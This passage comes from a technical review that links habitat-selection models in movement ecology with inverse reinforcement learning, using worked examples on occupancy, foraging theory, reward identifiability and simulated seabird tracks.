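| 0.50 | 2.00 | 67% |
| 0.75 | 2.80 | 74% |
| 0.90 | 3.45 | 78% |
| 0.99 | 3.94 | 80% |

In the first row, the animal's current habitat has no effect on where it goes next, and it chooses meadow two times in three. In the last row, it rarely gets a chance to cross. Its selection roughly doubles the chance of crossing into meadow when it is in forest near an edge, and roughly halves the chance of leaving when it is in meadow. Together, these effects produce a ratio of about 4.

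An observer who has only the occupancy map cannot separate the effect of preference from the effect of step length. An occupancy ratio of 4 to 1 could come from an animal with long steps and a weight of 4, or from one with short steps and a weight of 2. If a meadow plot and a forest plot were equally easy to reach, the first animal would choose meadow 80 percent of the time and the second 67 percent.

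### The square law and its limits

Moorcroft and Barnett had reached the square law earlier by another route in *Mechanistic home range models and resource selection analysis*, and called it surprising. They modelled an animal moving along a line, in the limit of very short and frequent steps. Its drift, the average movement towards better habitat, equals *m* × *w*′/*w*, where *m* is the variance of the animal's displacement per unit of time and *w*′ is the slope of *w*. Its diffusion, the random spreading, equals *m*/2. In the steady state, the slope of *u* divided by *u* equals drift divided by diffusion, which is 2*w*′/*w*, so *u* is proportional to *w* squared. This agrees with the detailed-balance formula in the limit of short steps.

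Their derivation works only if *w* changes smoothly. They found numerically that the square law failed close to a sharp edge between habitats but still described the overall pattern reasonably well. Barnett and Moorcroft's exact formula explains the failure. With weights of 1 and 2 on either side of an edge, and a kernel that falls off exponentially with distance, occupancy is 1 deep in the poor habitat and rises to 1.5 at the edge. It jumps to 3 just across the edge and rises to 4 deep in the better habitat. An ecologist would therefore measure a ratio of 2 by comparing narrow strips on either side of the edge, but 4 by comparing the interiors.

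The shape of a patch can therefore affect how much an animal uses it. Barnett and Moorcroft ran their model on a map of small-mammal density in Yellowstone's Lamar Valley, where a strip of prey-rich grassland is wide at its western end and narrow at its eastern end. The model gave both ends the same weight. When they reduced the simulated animal's typical step from 6 kilometres to 0.7, use of the western grassland rose substantially, while use of the eastern grassland hardly changed. With steps of 0.1 kilometres, shorter than the width of any part of the strip, the animal used both ends about equally.

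Avgar and colleagues found much the same in a simulation with a different movement rule, in which animals moved between neighbouring cells of a hexagonal grid. The power of *w* that best described occupancy was about 1.4 when habitat varied at random between cells and about 2 when it formed large patches.

Real animals probably fall at different points along this range. Potts and Börger (2022), in *How to scale up from animal movement decisions to spatiotemporal patterns*, give the example of an urban fox that can cross its territory in a few minutes. If its collar records at longer intervals, occupancy should follow *w* itself. They also explain that the exact formula requires the kernel to depend only on the length of a step and the selection weight only on its endpoint. The Yellowstone elk model meets neither condition, because elk tend to keep going in the same direction and are deterred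 by steep slopes along the step. Researchers have to calculate occupancy numerically or simulate it for such a model.

#### The recording interval

The estimated weight depends on how often the collar records a position, even when the animal behaves identically. In the two-habitat landscape with *q* = 0.9, an analyst who sees every step recovers a meadow weight of 2. An analyst who sees only every tenth position, and compares it with where the animal would have been after ten steps without selection, gets a weight of a little over 3. As the gaps between recorded positions get very long, the weight approaches the occupancy ratio of 3.45.

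Blackwell (2026), in *Consistent multiscale modelling of movement and habitat selection*, traces this to the form of the model. Chaining two one-hour steps, each a kernel multiplied by a weight, does not generally give a two-hour step of the same form. Comparing selection coefficients between a study with hourly positions and one with five-hourly positions is therefore likely to mislead, even for the same species and landscape.

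#### Occupancy from speed alone

The formula *w*(*x*) *Z*(*x*) also fails when the kernel is not symmetric, which happens whenever movement is slower on some ground than on other ground, as at the ford in the grid example.

Blackwell describes an extreme case in which an animal has no tendency to head towards good habitat. It wanders at random but moves faster through poor habitat, and this alone can produce any pattern of occupancy. If its random spreading is half as fast in one place as in another, it spends twice as much time there per unit area. Moorcroft and Barnett cite observations that coyotes adjust their pace in this way, taking shorter steps where prey is abundant. But deep snow could slow an animal just as much as abundant food, and the occupancy map would look the same in both cases.

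### Making the two levels agree

A resource selection function fitted to a year of positions and a step-selection function fitted to the same track can therefore give different coefficients for the same habitat. Michelot, Blackwell and Matthiopoulos (2019), in *Linking resource selection and step selection models for habitat preferences in animals*, argue that notation is part of the problem, because ecologists use *w* for both the long-run distribution and the local rule, although the two coincide only when the animal can reach everywhere in one step.

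Michelot and colleagues propose a movement rule whose long-run distribution is known in advance. They took the idea from Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of algorithms that draw samples from a complicated distribution by moving through it in small random steps. The designer of such an algorithm first chooses the target distribution, then builds steps that are certain to reproduce it. Michelot and colleagues treat the animal as the sampler and its long-run occupancy, π, as the target.

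In the "local Gibbs" model, an animal at *x* first picks a point *c* at random within a distance *r* of *x*. It then picks its next position within *r* of *c*, with probability proportional to π. Given *c*, the second choice doesn't depend on *x*. Any *c* that allows a move from *x* to *y* is equally likely to be picked for the move back, so the two flows balance and occupancy settles at exactly π. If the animal instead chose from a circle centred on itself, as in an ordinary step-selection model, the total weight in the circle around *x* would differ from the total around *y*, which is why *Z* appears in that model's occupancy formula.

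Michelot and colleagues simulated 500,000 positions at each of three values of *r*, and occupancy closely matched the target each time. An ordinary step-selection model with the same weights produced too many positions in the best habitat. They also fitted the new model to a simulated track of 3,000 positions and estimated coefficients of −0.86 and 4.15, where the true values were −1 and 4.

The fit shows that the method can recover its own parameters, but it is no evidence that animals move this way, because the track was simulated from the same model. The point *c* has no biological meaning, as Blackwell notes, and the simulated animal doesn't tend to keep going in one direction. Blackwell also constructs many other movement rules with a chosen long-run distribution. Some of them keep a heading and are in continuous time, which also means they don't depend on the recording interval.

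Blackwell's comparison of the short-step limits helps explain the disagreement. When the random spreading is the same, local drift equal to the slope of log *w* leads to occupancy proportional to *w* squared, and half that drift leads to occupancy proportional to *w*. A local weight of 2 and a long-run weight of 4 can therefore both be right about the same animal's movement. The error is using one where the other belongs, for example by treating a long-run weight as the odds in a direct choice.

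### How long to stay

So far each habitat has had a fixed weight, but a berry bush is worth less to a deer after ten minutes of eating than when the deer arrived. Potts and Börger point out that the steady-state formula doesn't apply when animals deplete what they are looking for, and that occupancy may then never settle. Foraging theory instead starts with how long an animal should stay in a patch whose food is running down.

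In *Optimal foraging, the marginal value theorem* (1976), Charnov argues that a forager should leave a patch when its rate of gain there falls to the average rate it can achieve across the environment, including travel time. If it stayed longer, it would gain less than it could elsewhere.

Suppose a forager that has spent *t* minutes in a patch has gained *G t*/(*h* + *t*), where *G* is the total food in the patch and *h* is the time it takes to eat half of it. All patches are identical, and the trip between them takes *T* minutes. The long-run rate of gain is

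*R* = *G t* / [(*h* + *t*)(*t* + *T*)]

Maximising *R* is the same as minimising (*h* + *t*)(*t* + *T*)/*t*, which expands to *t* + *h* + *T* + *hT*/*t*. Only the first and last terms depend on *t*. Their sum is smallest when *t* = √(*hT*), so this is the best length of stay.

If *h* is 4 minutes, a forager with a 1-minute trip should stay 2 minutes and one with a 9-minute trip should stay 6. An observer who measured liking by the length of a visit would conclude that the second forager liked its patches three times as much, although the patches are the same. An observer who used the share of time spent in patches would conclude that the first forager liked its patches more, because it spends 67 percent of its time in them (2 minutes of every 3) and the second spends 40 percent (6 of every 15).

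The best length of stay doesn't depend on the richness of the patches, *G*. Doubling the food in every patch doubles what the forager would gain by staying, but it also doubles what it would gain by leaving. Visits of 2 minutes could therefore occur in a rich habitat or a poor one.

Richness does affect how long a forager stays when patches differ. Suppose half of them hold 10 berries and half hold 40, the forager finds them at random, and *h* and *T* are both 4 minutes. It should leave each patch when its rate of gain there, *Gh*/(*h* + *t*)², falls to the overall rate *R*. Solving for both stays gives an *R* of about 1.74 berries a minute, with stays of 0.8 minutes in poor patches and 5.6 in rich ones. Longer visits indicate richer patches here, but only in rank order, because the forager stays seven times as long for four times the food. If every patch held 10 berries, it would stay 4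 minutes in each, so the richer patches elsewhere cut its stay in a poor patch by four fifths even though the poor patch is unchanged.

The theorem describes a forager that maximises its long-run rate of gain and knows that rate. A newcomer still learning about its surroundings might stay in a patch too long or leave too early. Central place foragers must also spend time and energy returning to the nest from every patch.

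### When others want the same patch

Other animals can use up a patch too, or get in the way. Fretwell and Lucas's ideal free distribution predicts that if each animal goes wherever it can do best, the better patches will fill up until competition cancels their advantage and every animal does equally well.

The simplest case is food that arrives at a steady rate and goes at once to whoever is there. Suppose 30 ducks share a pond where 20 items a minute arrive at one end and 10 at the other. If the ducks split in proportion to the food, with 20 at the first end and 10 at the second, each gets one item a minute. None has a reason to move, because a duck that switched ends would get slightly less. The presence of ten ducks at the poorer end does not show that they like it better, since any of them would do better at the richer end if it were alone on the pond.

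The number of animals in each habitat matches its supply of resources this closely only under particular conditions. In the earlier example of two habitats, growth rates per head start at 0.4 and 0.2 and fall by 0.01 with each added animal. The first 20 arrivals should all settle in the better habitat, because until then its growth rate is higher than that of the other habitat, even when the other is empty. Later arrivals split evenly between the two.

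| Total animals | Better habitat | Poorer habitat | Growth rate per head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 40 | 30 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 60 | 40 | 20 | 0 |

The poorer habitat looks unusable at first, then a third as good as the other, then half as good, although neither habitat has changed. Northrup and colleagues therefore define habitat selection as occurring at a given population density. A study that compares selection before and after a hunting season may be measuring the change in the number of animals.

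The prediction is often roughly right in tests. In *An evolutionarily stable feeding strategy in sticklebacks* (1979), Milinski fed six fish at the two ends of a tank, at a ratio of 5 to 1 in one experiment and 2 to 1 in another, and the fish split in about those proportions. In *Competitive foraging in mallards* (1982), Harper had people throw bread to ducks at two places on a pond, and the flock matched the supply within a minute or two. But a few dominant ducks got more than their share, so the headcount was as predicted even though the assumption of equal competitors was false.

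The most common departure from the predicted distribution is undermatching, in which too few animals use the better patch. Kennedy and Gray found it repeatedly in their review of experiments, *Can ecological theory predict the distribution of foraging animals?* (1993). The time and energy that travel takes are one plausible cause, since an animal won't switch patches if it would gain less than it used up on the trip. Animals may also fail to notice small differences between patches, or keep sampling the worse one to check whether it has improved.

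Unequal competitors can produce undermatching even with free travel and perfect knowledge. For example, 6 strong animals and 12 weak ones might share two patches where food arrives in a ratio of 2 to 1, with each strong animal competing as well as two weak ones. No animal gains by moving if the richer patch holds 4 strong and 8 weak animals and the poorer patch holds the rest, for a headcount of 12 to 6. The same is true if the richer patch holds all 6 strong animals and 4 weak ones, and the poorer patch holds the other 8 weak ones. The headcount is then 10 to 8, and an observer who relied on it would greatly underestimate the difference in food.

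Fretwell and Lucas also considered territorial animals, where residents keep newcomers out. In this "despotic" version, animals in the good habitat continue to do better than those elsewhere, because outsiders cannot move in until the advantage disappears. If the residents hold large territories, the good habitat can end up less crowded than the poor one.

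## How reward is inferred from visitation frequency

Inverse reinforcement learning can account for the difficulty of movement because researchers build the rules of movement, such as the effect of a current at a ford, into the model before they estimate rewards. The standard methods don't account for competition or depletion because they assume a single agent and places that give the same reward on every visit.

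### Matching feature counts

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) assumes that the reward in each state is a weighted sum of the state's features, *θ*·*f*(*s*). A feature might be 1 in meadow and 0 elsewhere. The reward of a path is the sum of the rewards in its states, so it depends only on the path's feature counts, such as how many of its states are meadow.

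Many weights can explain the same paths. If every weight is zero, for example, all paths are equally good and any behaviour is optimal. Many different probability distributions over paths also have the same average feature counts as the recorded ones. Ziebart and colleagues choose the distribution with the highest entropy, meaning the one that favours no path more than the averages require. When moves always succeed, it is

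*P*(path) = exp(*θ*·*f*_path) / *Z*(*θ*)

where *f*_path is the path's feature counts and *Z*(*θ*) is the sum of exp(*θ*·*f*_path) over every possible path. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a path 2.72 times as likely.

The best weights are those that make the recorded paths most probable. The slope of the log probability, averaged over the recorded paths, is

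slope = *f*_observed − Σ *D*(*s*) *f*(*s*)

where *f*_observed is the average feature count of the recorded paths and *D*(*s*) is the visitation frequency, the expected number of visits to state *s* under the current weights. If the agent crossed more meadow than the current weights predict, the slope for meadow is positive and its weight should rise. The fit is complete when the observed and expected counts match.

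Suppose a deer walks to water by one of three routes, which cross zero, one and two patches of meadow. Its trips cross 1.4 patches on average. With a meadow weight of 0, the routes are equally likely and the expected count is 1, which is 0.4 below the observed average, so the slope is 0.4. With a weight of 0.64, the routes have probabilities of 15, 29 and 55 percent. The expected count is then 1.4, which matches the observed average, so the slope is zero.

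A realistic map has too many paths to list. With four possible moves at each step, there are about a trillion paths of 20 steps. Ziebart and colleagues therefore calculate *D*(*s*) in two sweeps. The backward sweep starts where paths can end and computes, for each state, the sum of exp(reward) over all the paths that lead on from it. An action's share of that sum is the probability that the agent takes it. The forward sweep begins at the agent's starting point and uses these probabilities to calculate how likely the agent is to be in each state at each step. Adding up a state's probabilities over all steps gives *D*(*s*).

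Comparing whole paths avoids a bias in some earlier models, which treated each action as a separate choice based on the best route it led to. Ziebart and colleagues describe three equally good routes between two places, two of which share their first stretch. The earlier models give the separate route a probability of 50 percent and the other two 25 percent each, and these probabilities can change for the return journey because the routes branch in a different order. The maximum entropy model gives each route a probability of one third in both directions.

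The formula needs an adjustment when moves can fail. The approximation in the 2008 paper multiplies each path's weight by the probability of its chance outcomes. This works if chance has little effect on behaviour, but otherwise it overstates the appeal of gambles. Suppose one action gives a reward of 0 for certain and another gives 2 or −2 with equal probability, so both average 0. The approximation weights each action by its average exp(reward), which is 1 for the safe action and 3.76 for the gamble, so it predicts that the agent will gamble 79 percent of the time.

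Maximum causal entropy IRL, a later version, uses the expected reward and predicts 50 percent. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) described it as the most popular formulation of IRL at the time. In this version, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(*Q*), where *Q* is the action's immediate reward plus the discounted value expected afterwards.

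### The same equation in a selection function

A fitted exponential selection function satisfies the same kind of condition. Given a sample of available points, the log probability of the *n* used points is the sum of *b*·*x* over the used points minus *n* times the logarithm of Σ exp(*b*·*x*) over the available points. Setting its slope to zero gives

mean of *x* over used points = Σ *x* exp(*b*·*x*) / Σ exp(*b*·*x*)

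where both sums on the right run over the available points. The left side is the average feature where the animal went, and the right side is the average over the available land after weighting it by selection. Fithian and Hastie's condition for the slopes of the Poisson model has the same form. Replacing points with paths and features with feature counts turns this into the condition of Ziebart and colleagues.

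Ecologists specify availability with a sample of points, while IRL researchers specify it with the transition dynamics, which determine what paths exist. The IRL estimate depends on availability just as much. If there were ten routes to water that crossed no meadow, instead of one, an indifferent deer would cross only 0.25 patches per trip. The same average of 1.4 would then imply a meadow weight of 1.64 instead of 0.64. Ziebart and colleagues also made a decision about availability when they modelled drivers' routes, because they compared each recorded path only with a fixed set of reasonably good ones.

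Matching the feature counts guarantees good imitation but not correct weights. Ziebart and colleagues note that a model that matches them does as well as the agent did, whatever the agent's true weights. Similarly, selection coefficients reproduce an animal's use of its original landscape whichever boundary the analyst draws.

#### Learning to tell recorded steps from simulated ones

Adversarial IRL uses a classifier much like the logistic regression in a use-availability study. Finn and colleagues connected this approach to maximum entropy IRL in 2016, and Fu and colleagues developed it into a practical algorithm in 2018.

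The classifier is trained to distinguish the agent's recorded steps from steps generated by a simulated policy. With equal numbers of each, the ideal classifier's odds that a step was recorded are the density of recorded steps divided by the density of simulated ones, just as the odds in a use-availability regression depend on *f*_used/*f*_available. Fu and colleagues write the log odds as *g* − log *π*, where *π* is the simulated policy's probability of taking the action and *g* is a learned function.

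An ecologist's random points stay fixed, but training keeps changing the simulated policy to make its steps harder to distinguish from the recorded ones. If the two become indistinguishable, any given step is equally likely to be simulated or recorded, and *g* equals log *π*, the log of the agent's choice probabilities. These probabilities reflect both the immediate reward of an action and the value of where it leads. Fu and colleagues therefore give *g* separate terms for reward and value, although this separates the two only under further assumptions.

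### When selection measures value

Linearly solvable decision processes share the step-selection formula. *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* (Todorov, 2006) introduced these processes, in which the agent directly adjusts its chances of moving to each neighbouring state. The passive dynamics, *p*(*y*|*x*), are its chances of moving from state *x* to state *y* if it makes no effort. *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning* (2018) applies the model to worms and uses the passive dynamics to represent inertia, since a worm crawling in a straight line cannot turn suddenly towards food.

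Each step in state *x* costs the agent *q*(*x*), and it pays an additional control cost for departing from the passive dynamics. The control cost is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the chances it chooses and the passive ones. Let *v*(*x*) be the lowest total cost it can expect from *x* onward, and let *z*(*x*) = exp(−*v*(*x*)), which Todorov calls desirability. The agent's best choice is to move from *x* to *y* with probability

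*p*(*y*|*x*) *z*(*y*) / Σ *p*(*y*′|*x*) *z*(*y*′)

where the sum covers every state *y*′ within reach. This is a step-selection function with the passive dynamics as the movement kernel and *z* as the selection weight. If an animal plans ahead like this, its selection coefficients describe the value of places, including everything they lead to, and not their immediate reward.

Consider an agent with two cells, A and B, and a goal, G, where its journey ends. Without effort, it would stay in A or move to B with equal chance, and from B it would move to A or G with equal chance. Every step costs 0.5. Desirability satisfies

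*z*(*x*) = exp(−*q*(*x*)) Σ *p*(*y*|*x*) *z*(*y*)

which is a linear equation, hence "linearly solvable". With *z* equal to 1 at the goal and exp(−0.5) equal to 0.607, the equations are *z*(A) = 0.607 × (*z*(A) + *z*(B))/2 and *z*(B) = 0.607 × (*z*(A) + 1)/2.

| Cell | Cost per step | Total expected cost | Desirability | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1.88 | 0.152 | 30% stay, 70% to B |
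| B | 0.5 | 1.05 | 0.349 | 13% to A, 87% to G |
| G | 0 | 0 | 1 | Journey ends |

B looks 2.3 times as attractive as A because it is closer to the goal, even though each step carries the same penalty in both. A looks more attractive if judged by time spent, because an agent that starts in A spends an average of 1.65 steps there and 1.15 in B.

Rearranging the equation for *z* recovers the cost:

*q*(*x*) = log(mean *z* of the next cell) − log *z*(*x*)

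The mean is taken under the passive dynamics. From A, it is (0.152 + 0.349)/2 = 0.251, and log(0.251) − log(0.152) = 0.5. From B, it is (0.152 + 1)/2 = 0.576, and log(0.576) − log(0.349) = 0.5. Dvijotham and Todorov (2010) showed in *Inverse Optimal Control with Linearly-Solvable MDPs* that in this class of problems the agent's policy determines both its value function and its cost function.

The difference between value and cost matters when the landscape changes. Suppose a landslide closes the way from B to G and opens one from A to G, so that A and B swap roles. An analyst using the old selection weights would predict that an agent in B stays there 70 percent of the time, but solving the equations again with the same costs gives the correct prediction, that the agent moves to A 70 percent of the time.

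Schafer, Wikle and Hooten (2020), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Collective Animal Movement*, show the same effect in a simulated flock. They assigned the same immediate cost to every heading more than 25 degrees away from the group's. The expected total cost still differed among these headings because the passive dynamics did not let an agent turn more than 90 degrees in one step, so an agent facing backwards took longer to rejoin the group.

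Recovering the cost requires the right passive dynamics. If an analyst of the A and B example wrongly assumed that an agent making no effort would stay in A 80 percent of the time, its frequent moves to B would seem to take great effort. The equations would then give B a cost of −0.89, which is a reward. Maximum entropy IRL also includes an assumption about passive dynamics. Schafer and colleagues describe it as the special case in which the passive dynamics are uniform, so that without rewards the agent would make every possible move equally often.

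### Different rewards, the same behaviour

The linearly solvable model gives a unique answer partly because it assumes that the agent's rewards depend only on where it is, apart from a control cost of known form. If rewards can also depend on what the agent does, even a perfect record of its choices is not enough to determine the rewards.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe exactly what remains unknown for an agent that follows the softmax rule of maximum causal entropy IRL. Choose any function *v* of the state. The reward

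*r*(*s*, *a*) = log *π*(*a*|*s*) + *v*(*s*) − *γ* × (expected *v* of the next state)

then produces the observed choice probabilities *π*(*a*|*s*), and the value function is the chosen *v*. Here *γ* is the discount factor, and the softmax has its standard scale. Counting unknowns gives the same result. With 10 states and 4 actions there are 40 rewards to find. The choice probabilities in each state add up to one, so the record supplies only 30 independent numbers, and one free number remains for each state.

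For example, suppose a deer heads for either meadow or woodland each morning, regardless of where it spent the night, and always reaches the one it chooses. It chooses meadow two days in three, and its discount factor is 0.9. At least three explanations fit this behavior.

| Explanation | Extra reward for being in meadow | Extra reward for setting off towards meadow |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasant route | 0 | 0.69 |
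| Good food | 0.77 | 0 |
| Better food, hard route | 2.00 | −1.11 |

In each row, the second number plus 0.9 times the first is 0.69, the logarithm of 2, so the odds of choosing meadow are always 2 to 1. More mornings of data would make the estimate of the odds more precise but would not favour any explanation. The first row assumes *v* is constant. Cao and colleagues describe this as treating the agent as myopic, because only immediate rewards then affect its choices.

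Moving reward between states and the actions that lead to them is known as potential shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that adding *γΦ*(next state) − *Φ*(current state) to the reward, for any function *Φ*, leaves the best policy unchanged in every environment, provided the extra reward depends on the state the agent actually reaches. The deer gets its rewards for setting off no matter where it ends up, so the three explanations can make different predictions in other environments.

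An agent that always takes the best action would reveal even less than one that follows the softmax rule, because its choices show which action it ranks first but not by how much.

The record also contains no information about places the agent never visits. Cao and colleagues show that nobody can identify the reward of a state that the agent can't reach from its starting point. Rarely visited states can have the same problem in practice. In the flocking simulation, with 200 agents and 100 time steps, no agent moved into some of the headings that pointed almost directly away from the group. Schafer and colleagues could still calculate estimates for those headings, but only from their prior assumptions and smoothing between neighbouring headings.

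Better statistical methods do not remove either gap. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that for rewards built from a fixed list of features, the squared error in the weights is inversely proportional to the number of recorded trajectories, so four times as many trajectories roughly halve the error. But they weight the error by how strongly each change in the reward affects behaviour, so a change with no effect on behaviour adds nothing to the measured error, however large the change is. They also extend the identifiability results to continuous states and actions, where the reward is still determined only up to potential shaping and is undetermined in regions the agent never visits.

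### Watching agents in more than one environment

A second environment can distinguish explanations that predict the same behavior in the first. Suppose the deer moves to a valley of confusing gullies, where it ends up in the wrong habitat one time in four. Setting off for meadow now raises its chance of arriving there by only 50 percentage points, from 25 to 75 percent, so what it gets on arrival matters half as much to the choice. If the deer likes the route, it should still choose meadow 67 percent of the time. If the food is good, it should choose meadow 59 percent of the time, and if the food is even better but the route is hard, it should do so 45 percent of the time.

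Cao and colleagues prove that an agent's choices in two environments are usually enough to identify its reward up to an added constant, which has no effect on behaviour. This holds if the reward is the same in both environments and they differ sufficiently in their dynamics or in the agent's discount factor. Each environment allows its own free function *v*, but the two functions must give the same reward for every state and action. With enough different actions, this condition leaves only the constant undetermined.

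But the environments have to differ in the right way. A deer with a discount factor of 0.9 in the gullies weights the food on arrival by 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45. A less patient deer with a discount factor of 0.45 in the first valley gives it the same weight, so the two would behave identically under all three explanations. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the general problem. If shaping the reward one way in the first environment and another way in the second can produce the same new reward, the data from both will fit the original and the new reward equally well. When environments are nearly equivalent, small errors in the estimated choice probabilities can also become large errors in the inferred reward.

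#### Choosing the environments

In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Amin and Singh proposed that an experimenter could infer an agent's reward by observing it repeatedly in environments designed for that purpose. Recent work has focused on choosing these environments efficiently.

Each environment can reveal only some aspects of the reward, so the algorithm in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) chooses where to collect demonstrations. It first collects them from every available environment in turn until it has a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly picks the environment that would reveal most about the aspects that are still uncertain. In the paper's experiments, the algorithm needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods to learn a reward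 that transferred equally well. Its guarantees assume that the researcher knows which features matter and how random the agent's choices are, and the error grows if the researcher is wrong about the randomness.

Other kinds of evidence about the reward also depend on the environment. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) consider a teacher who knows the reward and tries to teach it to a learner through demonstrations, comparisons of two paths, corrections or emergency stops. They show that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave the reward ambiguous, so their method first chooses environments and then the feedback to give in each.

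In one example, demonstrations narrowed down the reward most when feedback was limited to five pieces, because each demonstration rules out many alternatives at once. With unlimited feedback, comparisons did best. A comparison can involve any two paths, including ones a well-informed agent would never take, so it can provide information that no record of the agent's own movements contains.

#### Pooling different agents

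Most of these results assume that every recorded agent has the same reward. Tran, Wan and colleagues instead pool data from agents with different rewards in a single environment (*Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). They assume that a small number of shared patterns, mixed in different proportions, can describe every agent's choices. If one commuter never uses the northern train line, data from commuters who make similar choices elsewhere can help predict what that commuter would do there.

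Pooling data across agents can fill gaps in an individual's record if the shared patterns are real and the agents who visit each place differ enough to reveal them. It does not resolve the ambiguity caused by potential shaping. Tran and colleagues address this by assuming they know a particular weighted average of the rewards for the actions in each state, which fixes the free number that Cao and colleagues identified. If that average is wrong, the inferred rewards may still reproduce the original behaviour but fail to predict what happens when a line closes.

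#### The ecological equivalent

Ecologists can get similar information by tracking animals in landscapes with different mixtures of habitat. Comparing two landscapes can suggest that the waterside animal has a fixed daily need, which data from one landscape cannot reveal. If the animal with 50 recorded locations were also tracked in a second valley, the new data could rule out at least one of the two selection models that fitted those locations equally well.

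The theorems also suggest how to choose study sites. A second valley with more meadow but the same distances, barriers and dangers might add little information, because the animal would face much the same trade-offs. A valley where meadow is harder to reach or leads somewhere different would make it easier to separate the attraction of the meadow itself from the attraction of what lies beyond it.

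But an ecologist can rarely ensure that only the dynamics change. Deer in two valleys may differ in hunger, experience or the number of competitors they face, any of which can change what a meadow is worth to them. Following the same animal as its surroundings change avoids some of these differences. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that one agent in an environment that varies over time can replace several agents in different environments, if its reward stays fixed and it adapts to each change. A new fence might meet these conditions, but a heavy snowfall probably would not, because it buries food and increases the animal's need for it as well as making travel harder.

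### Preferences and beliefs

Economists have studied much the same problem as dynamic discrete choice, inferring people's preferences from a series of decisions with uncertain consequences. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare the two fields and find that, under common assumptions, both use the same softmax choice probabilities and closely related equations for value.

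Maximum entropy IRL and dynamic discrete choice models explain the randomness of choices differently. Maximum entropy IRL treats the agent's behaviour as noisy. In dynamic discrete choice models, the agent always takes the best available action, but its decision depends partly on circumstances the researcher can't see. If a deer avoids a meadow on mornings when it smells wolves, its behaviour would look random to anyone who had only its GPS track.

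Economists want to recover preferences mainly to predict how people will respond to unprecedented changes. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The tax had varied so little that researchers could not tell directly from past data what a large cut would do, so they estimated car owners' preferences and used them to simulate other tax rates. Economists call this kind of model structural, and an inferred reward function is structural in the same sense. A selection coefficient is what they call reduced-form, because it summarises behaviour without trying to explain it.

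A structural model needs to include agents' beliefs about the consequences of their actions, because choices depend on both beliefs and preferences. Suppose an animal chooses a distant patch over a nearby one 73 percent of the time, which under the softmax rule implies an expected advantage of 1. The animal would make the same choices whether it valued the distant food at 2 and expected to find it half the time, or valued it at 1.25 and expected to find it 80 percent of the time.

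Researchers often assume that the agent's beliefs are correct. Cao and colleagues, for example, show how to estimate the transition probabilities from the recorded moves and assume that the agent plans with those same probabilities. The assumption may be reasonable for a deer that has lived in a valley for years, but much less so for one that has just arrived.

A second environment can also mislead a researcher if the deer has mistaken beliefs about it. Suppose the deer chooses meadow only for its good food, but hasn't yet learned that it will lose its way in the gullies one time in four. It will keep choosing meadow 67 percent of the time, as it did in the first valley. A researcher who assumes the deer knows the risk will expect 59 percent if food is the reason, and on seeing 67 percent will wrongly conclude that the deer cares about the route and not the food.

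## Simulations in which the true preference is known

A real animal's true preferences are unknown. *An introduction to statistical models used to characterize species-habitat associations* fits three kinds of model to the track of one ringed seal. A resource selection function indicated that the seal selected areas with diverse prey, while step-selection functions showed no clear relationship with prey diversity. A third model, which sorts the track into types of behaviour, showed a positive relationship when the seal was moving slowly. The models measure different things, so all three might be right, but the track can't confirm any of them.

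In a simulation, researchers set the animal's preference themselves, so they can measure the error in each estimate of it. The test is more informative when they generate the movement tracks with one model and analyse them with another, though real animals may still move or decide in ways that neither model allows for.

### Birds that commute from a colony

Central place foragers, animals that return to a nest or den, must cross the habitat around it on every trip, which can make that habitat look preferred.

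Suppose a colony sits on a tiny island, with shallow water out to 5 kilometres and deep water from there to the edge of the study area at 25 kilometres. A bird flies straight out to 20 kilometres, feeds there for as long as the flight took, and flies straight back. It spends a quarter of each flight, or a sixth of the whole trip, over shallow water. But shallow water covers only 4 percent of the study area, so the bird spends on average 4.8 times as long over a hectare of shallow water as over a hectare of deep water, even though it feeds only in deep water. *Accounting for central place foraging constraints in habitat selection studies* (Benhamou and Courbin, 2023) is one paper that addresses this problem.

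Redefining availability at every step removes most of the illusion. When the bird is 2 kilometres from the colony and can fly about 600 metres in the next minute, it can reach only shallow water, so that step provides no evidence of preference. The estimate then depends only on steps that could have ended in either habitat.

Bouchet, Couto and colleagues tested habitat selection models on simulated seabirds in *Modelling wildlife habitat selection from tracking data*, the 2026 revision of *Modelling habitat selection using tracking data from central place foraging species*. Their map was a 50 by 50 kilometre chequerboard of suitable and unsuitable habitat in 2.5-kilometre squares, with a colony in the middle. The two habitats therefore covered equal areas, and neither was systematically closer to the colony.

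The researchers simulated 1,000 birds making 25 trips each, with movements based on those of kittiwakes. On each trip, a bird flew out, searched, foraged and flew home. It averaged 572 metres a minute when commuting, 350 when searching and 108 when foraging. At each minute, the simulation drew 10,000 possible next positions and picked one, giving extra weight to suitable habitat. A selection coefficient, which the researchers varied from 0 to 1.5, determined this extra weight. They also simulated birds that never had to return home, for 360 minutes each.

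The researchers fitted the models to only 50 of the 1,000 birds, to imitate a real tracking study. *Modelling Approaches*, an appendix containing their code, reports results for commuting birds with a true coefficient of 1.0, which makes a suitable position 2.7 times as likely as an equally reachable unsuitable one.

| Model | What it treats as available | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Poisson model, all positions | Whole map | 1.41 |
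| Poisson model, a random 10% of positions | Whole map | 1.42 |
| The same 10%, with a term for unexplained clustering | Whole map | 1.42 |
| Counts in 500-metre cells | Whole map | 1.28 |
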